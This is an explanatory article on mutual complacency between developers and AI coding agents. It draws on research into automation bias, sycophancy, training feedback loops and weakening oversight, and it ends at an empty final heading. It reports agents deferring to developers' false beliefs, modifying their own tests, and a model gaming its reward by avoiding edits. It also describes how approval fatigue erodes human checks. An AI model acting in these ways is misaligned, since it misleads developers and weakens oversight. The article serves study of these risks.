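# Mutual complacency between developers and AI coding assistants

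## Coding assistants and what complacency means

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or changes software code on a developer's behalf. Some assistants finish a line while the developer types, while others take on a whole task and return a finished change. All of them make mistakes, and the developer who asked for the work usually has to catch them. Mutual complacency is a suspected problem in which developers who see an assistant succeed check it less, assistants go along with developers' mistaken ideas, and each habit may strengthen the other. The developer's side of the problem is much older than coding assistants. Research on why people stop watching machines that mostly work began with autopilots and industrial plants, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

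### Completion, chat and agents

With code completion, the developer still decides what to build, in which file and in what order. The tool proposes the next few words or lines, and the developer presses a key to keep them or goes on typing to ignore them.

A developer using a chat assistant describes a problem and gets back a block of code, usually with an explanation. The developer then pastes the code into the project, runs it, and returns with the error message if it fails. This routine is clumsy, but it requires the developer to handle every piece of code.

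A coding agent takes over most of those steps. Given a goal, it plans the change, edits the files, runs commands and tests, reads the results and tries again, often without input from the developer. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One participant contrasted the old copying and pasting with using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and said that one request was now enough, but that they no longer did the thinking that used to go with the back-and-forth.

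Agents have spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Older tools remain in use alongside them. Of the 203 agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed, more than half also used conversational AI for coding.

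### Where a developer can check

With code completion, the one obvious time to check a suggestion is when the developer decides whether to accept it. The suggestion is short, and the developer already has the surrounding code in mind.

An agent's work has more checkpoints, and they are further apart. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a password-reset page to a website. Before the agent starts, the developer can write standing instructions, forbid certain commands and review the agent's plan. While it works, the agent may stop at a permission prompt, a request for approval before it runs a command or opens a file. Many agents also have an auto-approval setting, which lets them act without asking each time. Afterwards, the developer can run tests, small programs that check whether the new code produces the expected results, and read the diff, which shows every line the agent added or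 removed. On a team, the change then usually goes into a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging the change into the shared code.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents at four points: setup, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review after it. Monitoring was rare, and most of the 17 never checked the agent's reasoning as it worked, possibly because they handed over small tasks that finished quickly. In the later survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Both findings are self-reported, and "watching" may mean anything from reading closely to glancing at a scrolling window.

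Developers report putting most of their effort into review after the run, and they do it largely by hand. In the same survey, 63% compared the output with the requirements and 56% inspected diffs, while 38% relied on automated tests and 21% on another developer.

These checks cannot replace one another. An agent that deletes data or opens a file of passwords may leave no trace in the diff, so the permission prompt can be the only place to stop it. But the prompt reveals little about whether the finished code is correct. Developers who are careful at one check are not reliably careful at the other. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely.

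Tests catch only what their writer thought to test, so *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) treats them as a proxy for correctness, one that may not suit the task or the user's expertise. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) adds that agents may modify their own tests. An error that passes the available tests and gives no other outward sign is a silent defect. Finding one generally means reading the code, and there is now a great deal of it. The same case study cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after agents arrived. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

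### Why monitoring fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of this predicament, writing about industrial process plants with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can, then ask a human operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to the watching. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and an operator whose system has run acceptably for a long time will not. Making the operator keep a log does not help either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

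Even an operator whose attention never lapsed would face a second difficulty. The plant's owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but they ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

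Only some of this applies to software. A developer can read a diff slowly, reread it, or return to it the next day, so the half-hour limit applies to watching an agent run and much less to reviewing what it produced. The second difficulty applies more. A developer who receives a change across a dozen files, built on a library they barely know, often judges only whether it looks right, and 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process can no longer be saved, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Code written by an agent can hide faults in much the same way. If it swallows an error and continues with a default value, the program keeps running and the developer sees nothing wrong.

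Bainbridge's operator has little to do except watch, but most developers are busy with other tasks, so a different finding is more relevant to them. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the empirical studies, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Manual work stops unless the person attends to it, whereas the automated task continues regardless and usually turns out fine. Attention therefore moves to the manual work, and the effect of neglecting the automated task doesn't show until the automation fails.

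Coding agents are almost designed to divide a developer's attention, since people hand over a task largely to be free for another one. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else, and coming back only to inspect what it had built. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, a second task may be enough to make a developer miss a failure, even if the developer is neither lazy nor credulous.

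### Complacency, bias and calibrated reliance

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant, so that failures go unnoticed. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion over other evidence that one has or could easily get. Researchers long treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey combined them in a single model built around attention, and they do overlap in practice. For coding, the difference that matters is that in a clear case of bias the developer has contrary evidence and follows the assistant anyway, while in a clear case of complacency the developer never looks for it.

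Both depart from calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool as much as its reliability on the task justifies. The idea comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that defined calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of the automation.

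Lee and See drew two further distinctions that help with coding assistants. The first is between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. A developer may distrust an agent's work but merge it anyway because the release is due in an hour, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that reliance. The second is between calibration and resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. An assistant might be excellent at routine web forms and poor at code in which several processes share the same data. A developer who trusts it moderately with both is about right on average, but trusts it too little with the forms and too much with the shared-data code.

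Three invented cases show the terms at work.

A developer asks an agent for a script to rename 200 photographs in a copied folder, runs it without reading it, glances at the result and deletes the script. If the script had gone wrong, the developer could have copied the folder again, so this is calibrated reliance even though they checked almost nothing. Similarly, one developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes when they only needed a demonstration.

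In the second case, the documentation states that a function takes its time limit in seconds, but the assistant suggests 5000, as if the unit were milliseconds. The developer has read the documentation but assumes the suggestion is correct and accepts it, which is automation bias. The program will now wait 83 minutes instead of the five seconds the developer wanted.

The third developer asks an agent to change how an online shop retries a failed card payment. Every test passes, and the developer merges the change without opening the diff. The new code charges some customers twice because it retries payments that went through but whose confirmation was lost. No test covers this case. Nothing on the screen contradicted the agent, but the developer was still complacent in accepting passing tests as sufficient for a change that moves other people's money. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers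 treating passing tests as a guarantee of correctness, though several of them added that this works only if the tests are good.

One developer in that study admitted to trusting the model about a library they had never used, which Dhanorkar and colleagues count as a sign of automation bias. Whether it counts as complacency under the definition above depends on how easily the developer could have looked the library up.

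### When little checking is reasonable

The developer with the photographs and the developer with the payments did much the same thing. A recording of their screens would show two people accepting an agent's work unread. What separates them is the surrounding facts, and a rough formula makes these explicit. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a defect the earlier checks have missed, *d* the chance that a further check would find it, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. The check is worth making when

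*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the renaming script has a 10% chance of being wrong, reading it would catch half of such errors, and an error would take ten minutes to fix. Reading it then saves half a minute on average, which does not justify five minutes of reading. Suppose the payment change has only a 2% chance of hiding a defect, but a defect would take 100 hours of refunds and repair. A 20-minute review with the same 50% chance of catching the defect saves an hour on average, so it is well worth doing. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how the more reliable piece of work can be the one that needs checking. Developers can also check too much, as when they waste time poring over the renaming script.

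Checking an assistant's code takes substantial time and effort. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites one study in which verification took 22.4% of session time, and another in which reviews of agent-written code could need more interaction than reviews of human-written code. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that each request for a fix meant reviewing everything again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code to change something as small as a font size.

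People do seem to weigh some of this up. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked the AI's work more or less closely according to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One examined the work at first, then stopped after deciding that the system was doing a good job. That could be sound learning from experience or the start of complacency, depending on whether the work was good, which cannot be determined from an interview. The person's own impression is also a poor guide, because it rests only on the failures they noticed.

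Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that developers' shortcuts are necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex to check in full, rather than laziness. They are probably right about much everyday work. But they did not count defects, and 12 of their 17 developers worked at a single large technology company, so their study cannot show which shortcuts were safe. They also did not test the agent's side of mutual complacency, which is whether an agent raises fewer objections with a developer who checks less.

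Heavy checking can also mislead an observer. One of the 17 developers shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and reported reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". Measured by lines read, the review was thorough, but *d* may have been close to zero. To judge whether this developer or a more casual one checked enough, an observer would need to know how often the agent's changes were wrong and what a competent reader would have caught. Records of ordinary work seldom contain either figure, but an experimenter who plants the defects knows where they are.

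## How complacency on one side could feed the other

A developer who checks too little and an assistant that seldom objects would each cause trouble alone. Mutual complacency is a stronger claim, since it holds that each habit makes the other worse. The argument for it has four premises:

1. When an assistant appears to succeed, developers check it less.
2. Less checking leaves silent defects undiscovered, so the assistant looks better than it is.
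3. Assistants often defer to developers who are mistaken, which removes a failure cue, a visible sign that the work may be wrong.
4. When developers approve work that rests on a mistaken idea, the assistant becomes more likely to defer again.

When an assistant's work seems to succeed, developers can start checking it less, find fewer of its defects, and then check even less. The assistant need not do anything to sustain this cycle, but if it defers to the developer, it contributes by withholding a warning. The complacency is mutual only if the developer's approval also changes what the assistant does later, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise.

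### A retry that charges customers twice

In the earlier example of the online shop that charged some customers twice, the change behind the double charges came out of a conversation between a developer and a coding agent. The shop's checkout page sometimes stops with a timeout error. The developer blames a slow database and asks the agent to make checkout try again whenever it times out. The delay actually comes from the company that processes card payments. On busy days, that company takes the customer's money but confirms the payment only after the shop has stopped waiting.

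The agent adds the retry and writes a test in which the database fails once and then recovers. The test passes, the developer approves the change without reading it, and the timeout errors become rare. But each retry runs the whole checkout again, including the payment.

Either side could have prevented the double charges. The shop's logs record how long each step takes, so the agent could have found that the database was responding in milliseconds and told the developer. A developer reading the diff might have asked what happens if the first payment went through. The usual safeguard is to send both requests with the same unique key, so that the payment company recognises the second as a repeat. Neither the agent nor the developer checked, and the developer remembers a quick fix that worked.

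### Success and checking

By the time of the retry, the developer may have merged dozens of the agent's changes without trouble, so reading another diff may seem like a waste of time. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking less carefully in this way. One also said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

The loop depends only on developers checking less, whether or not anyone is at fault. One objection is that the premise faults developers for learning from experience. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. They have a point about the word, because someone who checks as much as the risks warrant will still miss some defects.

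A more serious problem for the idea of a loop is that checking may be low from the start. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. People tended to rely heavily on its advice in the early conversations, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that the advice was wrong. If developers behave the same way, an assistant's successes keep checking low rather than reduce it, so the loop has less of a decline to amplify.

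### What unread code hides

Less checking can make an unchanged tool look better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a defect and 60% of those defects are silent. The rest crash the program or cause a test to fail, so the developer learns of them without reading any code. Suppose also that a close check finds half of the silent defects.

| Share of all changes | Close checks on 80% | Close checks on 20% |
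|---|---|---|
| Defects that show themselves | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Silent defects that close checks find | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Failures the developer sees | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Defects that ship | 3.6% | 5.4% |

The developer sees more than 25% fewer failures, even though 50% more defects reach customers. Anyone who judged the agent by the failures they saw would conclude that it had improved, and might check its work even less.

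Jones and colleagues found something similar when they withheld the right answers. Their participants discussed five questions with a chatbot that always argued for the correct answer in some groups and for the wrong one in others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, which Jones and colleagues count as equally persuasive. The study covered five conversations about physics and probability, not months of programming, but a developer who merges unread code also gets no feedback on its silent defects.

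There is also a mathematical reason to expect inflated impressions. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who averages a few results and then decides how many more to collect. If the learner collects fewer after a good start than after a bad one, the final average will tend to be too high, because less new data dilutes a lucky start than an unlucky one. Denrell gives an example of the opposite bias, in which the learner takes ten more results if the first two have a positive average but only one more if the average is negative. The final estimate is then 0.14 standard deviations too low on average. Swapping the sample sizes would make it too high by the same amount.

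Denrell adds that the bias disappears as samples accumulate, but the theorem assumes that every observation is a fair one. A developer who skips the diff sees passing tests and counts the change as a success, so merging hundreds of changes this way doesn't correct the estimate. If the developer in the table closely checked 20% of changes, they would keep seeing failures in about 4.6% of all changes, however many they merged.

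The best reason to doubt the second premise is that users may notice silent defects and report them. Customers who are charged twice complain, usually within days, and their complaints supply the feedback that the developer skipped. How much this helps depends on whether the complaint reaches the person who approved the change and whether that person connects it with the agent. Both are likely for a double charge, but a security hole might go unnoticed for years.

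### Deference, sycophancy and the complacent assistant

Deference means acting on a user's claim or plan without testing it, or without voicing an objection. The agent deferred when it added the retry without opening the logs. It would also have deferred if it had read the logs, seen that the database was fast, and still added the retry without saying so. Sycophancy is a narrower term for deference or praise that comes from a learned tendency to please the user.

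The diff alone would not show which of the two produced the retry. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to separate them by telling language models, the systems behind these assistants, that only a private grader would see their answers. The models followed a user's false belief about as often as they did when the user would see the reply. They also followed false claims from other sources, more often when the source seemed reliable. Much of what people call sycophancy may therefore be a tendency to give too much weight to whatever the prompt contains.

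In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) would drop the word "sycophancy" for language models, because a sycophant acts for advantage and a model has no motives. They prefer "complacency", meaning a tendency not to question what the user says or look for information that might correct it. They suggest measuring it by how often a model accepts a false premise without challenge, or offers a correction unasked. The agent that added the retry was complacent in this sense, because it did not consult the available logs. The word describes what the agent did and does not imply that it felt satisfied.

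One can argue against the third premise that deference is usually right. The developer often knows things the agent does not, such as that the team moved the database last week, and an agent that investigated every instruction would be slow and tiresome. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) found that every model they tested was more deferential when given a task than in conversation, but even they grant that going along with an instruction's premise is often desirable.

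Deference may also be hard to remove without damage. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad had a user suggest an answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. The suggested answer was correct on half of the questions. Opus 5 was less deferential partly because it resisted suggestions even from a credible source. This makes a remedy harder to find, but it does not refute the premise, since an assistant that is usually right to go along still gives no warning when doing so is a mistake.

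### Three speeds

The developer's approval of the retry could affect later deference at three speeds.

Complacency on one side could feed the other fastest within a single conversation. A language model produces each reply from the text so far, which now includes the developer's theory about the database and an approved change based on it. If the developer next reports that refunds are timing out too, the agent has an obvious precedent for adding another retry. A new conversation without that history would not include the precedent.

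Saved settings and memory can carry the effect from one session to the next. A developer who has approved fifty harmless commands may turn on auto-approval, which changes every later session even though the model stays the same. Many agents also keep notes about the user and the project. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses the term "persistent sycophancy" for when an agent writes down a claim it accepted from a user, then relies on the note in a later chat without access to the original conversation. In the shop, the note might read "checkout timeouts come from the database". The agent would then start from the developer's mistake even if a colleague made the next request.

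*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that simply reread the chat history, and attributed much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building them.

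The slowest route is through training, though it is no longer very slow. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' responses to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns those responses into reward signals and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. The reported results include a 2.28% rise in edits that persist in the codebase and a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. The retry would have looked good on both measures until the complaints arrived. Training also spreads the effect to developers who still read every diff, because their assistant is shaped partly by the approvals of developers who don't.

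Whether such training increases deference depends on what it rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition for training on human preferences. Let *A* be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, let *r* be the reward, and let *β* be the strength of the training. When *β* is small, the change in the rate of endorsement is approximately

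*β* × Cov(*A*, *r*),

where the covariance is over the responses the model gave before training. Deference grows if the responses that agree with the mistake earn more reward on average than those that correct it, and shrinks if they earn less.

In at least one case, user approval seems to have helped make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company withdrew the update within days. However, GPT-4o was a general chatbot, and the users were rating its replies rather than merging its code.

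The condition also leads to the main objection to the fourth premise, which is that approval does not necessarily reward agreement. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and at one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. The model was avoiding penalties rather than expressing honest doubt, but its behavior shows that training on developers' responses can produce more questions as well as fewer.

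Some coding rewards depend on whether the code passes its tests rather than on human approval. These would weaken the loop where the tests are good. In the shop example, the only relevant test checked the developer's mistaken theory, so a reward based on it would also have favoured the retry.

### Loop gain

Even if all four premises hold, the loop might be too weak to matter. Suppose that deadline pressure leads a team to cut its close checks by 30 percentage points, from 80% of changes to 50%. The assistant then objects less often, and without those objections the team checks less still. The loop gain, *g*, is the size of this further drop divided by the drop that set it off. If *g* is one half and stays there, the first 30 points bring another 15, then 7.5, and so on. The total is

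30 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = 30 / (1 − *g*),

or 60 points, and the team settles at 20%.

On the table's invented figures, the deadline alone would raise shipped defects from 3.6% of changes to 4.5%, and the loop would raise them further to 5.4%. With a gain of 0.1, the total drop in checking would be about 33 points, and hardly anyone would notice the loop. With a gain of 1 or more, checking keeps falling until it reaches zero or something outside the loop, such as a run of customer complaints, stops the decline.

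The gain is the product of how much the assistant's objections decline when checking drops and how much checking drops when objections decline. If either response is zero, so is the gain. A study of only developers or only assistants therefore cannot establish mutual complacency, however large an effect it finds.

### The closest published argument

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper from August 2026, comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill needed to supervise them. It also describes a "potential oversight feedback loop" in which tired or disengaged people approve an agent's plans quickly and the company treats those approvals as evidence of success. Training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified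 plans that are easy to skim, which make careful oversight even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is no longer a reliable sign that work is correct and well examined.

The loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe overlaps with the four premises but does not match them. The human side depends more on fatigue and lost skill than on a run of successes. On the agent's side, the loop operates only through training and concerns any work that is easy to approve, including but not limited to deference to a mistaken developer. They propose testing for the loop by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as the user shows more signs of fatigue, but they do not report such a test.

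They also dispute the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it runs. Nor do they accept that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because the preferences would come from the same worn-down people. They add that companies are turning to feedback from AI systems, which makes human feedback a less reliable corrective. However, a company that trains less on human approval also gives careless approvals less influence over the next model.

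Related arguments about chatbots do not depend on the user being careless. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. When it replies sycophantically, the chatbot picks the evidence that best supports the view the user has just voiced, and the user can grow steadily more certain of something false. The chatbot's degree of sycophancy is fixed, so the model illustrates how sycophancy misleads people, but not whether their approval makes chatbots more sycophantic.

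### Two rival explanations

Developers may be checking less simply because the tools have improved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who knows a tool's true error rate and checks just enough to minimise total time, including the time that missed errors cost later. Let *t* be the average time it takes to find a defect, *R* the time to repair it and *L*, as before, the loss if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only while the tool's error rate is above

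*t* / (*L* − *R*).

If finding a defect takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, further checking is worthwhile only while the chance of a remaining defect is above about 0.85%. As the tool's defect rate falls towards that threshold, the worker checks less and less, but the rate at which defects get through stays at about 0.85%. A worker who overestimates the tool also checks less, but lets more defects through.

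Both explanations are therefore compatible with less checking and fewer visible failures. Shipped defects are more informative. If the agent in the table had halved its defect rate to 5% while close checks fell to 20%, shipped defects would have dropped from 3.6% of changes to 2.7%, instead of rising to 5.4%.

A developer also needs evidence of how well the tool performs to delegate sensibly, and stops collecting it once they stop checking. In Lijo's example, a developer would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect to show with 95% confidence that the tool was below the threshold.

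Shipped defects could rise even if developers had judged their tools correctly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who are fully rational but do not bear all the consequences of failure. A tiny difference in a worker's ability to verify the AI's output can change the worker's best choice from delegating with checks to delegating without them, which can leave the employer worse off. In the shop, the developer gets the credit for closing the ticket while the support staff deal with the refunds. Checking could drop sharply in a short time even if the developer is unbiased and the assistant has not changed.

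The other rival explanation is that both sides changed over the same period for separate reasons. An employer may demand faster releases in the same year that the company behind the assistant trains it to be more agreeable because, as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found, users trust agreeable models more. Developers would then check less and the assistant would defer more, even if neither affected the other. This would be hard to distinguish from a feedback loop using records of ordinary work, but an experimenter could do so by changing one side at a time. One experiment would give similar developers assistants that object at different rates and measure how much the developers check. Another would give the same assistant careful and careless reviewers and count its later objections.

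## How checking changes over a working session

The loop's first premise is that developers check an assistant less once it appears to succeed. This is the easiest premise to test, because a single working session may be long enough to see the change. An experimenter can plant defects in an agent's work and count how many the developer misses. But this tests only the developer's half of the loop, because the experimenter decides in advance what the agent will do, so the agent cannot start objecting less to a developer who checks less.

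### Six tasks with planted defects

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment of this kind. They asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. One task was to write a function that adds up a member's charges and refunds. Six participants described themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks that came with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements.

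Participants could submit a task only after the checks passed, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They worked in two rounds of three tasks, with one task of each kind per round, and saw the results for their first three solutions before starting the second round.

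### What the extra checks achieved

Data for one task are missing, which leaves 71 cases of a silent defect. Participants did some checking beyond what was required in 65 of them, but the defect was fixed in only 28.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory check | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
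| They produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| They fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| They fixed it without a targeted check | 2 |

General checks account for more than half of the failures. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code would not necessarily expose this. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would expect a total of zero and see the full charge instead. Of the 40 cases where participants examined a specific risk in the requirements, 35 produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and 26 ended in a fix.

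Counting every extra check gives a checking rate of 92%, but many of those checks had little chance of finding the defect.

Participants also found some defects more often than others. Nine of 12 fixed the billing function. In another task, the agent's function for merging overlapping class times also wrongly merged back-to-back classes, and only one participant in 12 fixed it. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects Dissanayake and colleagues chose.

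Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. But they were also not typing for more of the time on the tasks they got right (62% against 43%), which would fit with stopping to read or think. A tool that measured attention by keystrokes could easily rate the more careful participants as less careful.

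Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. The beginner and advanced groups were small, but the results give little reason to hope that developers will learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

### Confidence in wrong answers

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect survived. Seeing their results after the first round barely changed their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks, which went from 4.17 to 4.09.

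Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Because the ratings came afterwards, finding a defect may itself have made people feel more thorough. Still, people seem to have had some idea of how hard they had looked, though it had little effect on how sure they were.

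Judging generated code is difficult even for people who have no other task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge ten assertions each, a mix of correct and incorrect ones written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true, here about a function's result, and raises an error if it is false.

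The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. For a function that listed the items two lists had in common, 92% of the programmers recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% spotted the incorrect one, which failed if the first list contained the same shared item twice.

Approval at these rates provides little assurance. If 90% of a model's assertions were correct, about 93% of those the programmers approved would be correct.

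Participants were also quicker to accept an incorrect assertion (97 seconds on average) than to reject one (123 seconds). Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they worked. These programmers judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example that would make it fail. Usually, though, they already suspected a mistake and used the example to confirm it. If a plausible mistake arouses no suspicion, people may never look for the example that would expose it. This could be why so many participants in the agent experiment made only general checks.

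Overall, written explanations did not help. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were more confident than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99), but no more accurate.

The assertions came from models of the GPT-3.5 generation, and a current model's mistakes may be rarer or harder to see. Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers did better. Their participants judged assertions in an online survey, whereas Dissanayake's could run the code on their own examples, and skill may matter more for designing a test than for reading. More important for the feedback loop, the survey participants missed about half of the incorrect assertions without first watching an assistant succeed for hours, so missed defects alone are not evidence that complacency is growing.

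### After a visible failure

In the agent experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success may be enough to undo the effect. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive because the 11 cases came from only six people.

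Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it about 39% of the time, which is another reason for doubt. If the effect of a failure wore off, detection should have returned to roughly that level, not dropped to 9%. The 50% rate straight after a failure is not far above 39%, so most of the contrast comes from six people doing unusually badly. The comparison is also less clear in the second round, because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

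Over the whole session, participants got better at finding silent defects, fixing 28% in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds, but in the second, more of the checks addressed the task's requirements and participants more often understood what they had found. After failing a task they thought they had done well on, one participant decided that "there might be a trap in the questions".

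This improvement does not refute the first premise, because participants had practised and had just received a report on their mistakes. Few developers get a list of their silent defects during a working day. Still, the result suggests that a decline in checking is avoidable, at least over a short session with prompt feedback.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Approving an agent's commands is more repetitive than reviewing its code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on command approval with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being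 evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default replacement for most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of all permission prompts in ordinary use, so testers late in a session were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users are to refuse any command.

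This looks like the decline expected from the first premise, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random, or how many testers saw it early and how many late.

The omission matters because people who approve quickly get through more prompts. Suppose that careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 2%, however long they have been working. If careful testers made up five-sixths of those who saw the command early but only one-sixth of those who saw it late, the refusal rate would fall from 17% to 5%, reproducing the published decline even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Choosing the command's position at random would remove most of this problem, though testers who finished before reaching their assigned prompt would still be missing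 from the late group.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made the automated check the default. More than four months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had argued that repeated prompts lead to "approval fatigue". This interest is no reason to dismiss the low overall rate, which came from more than a thousand people and does not depend on when they saw the command. The evidence for the decline is weaker until someone repeats the experiment with the command placed at random and reports the size of each group.

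### Effort and fatigue

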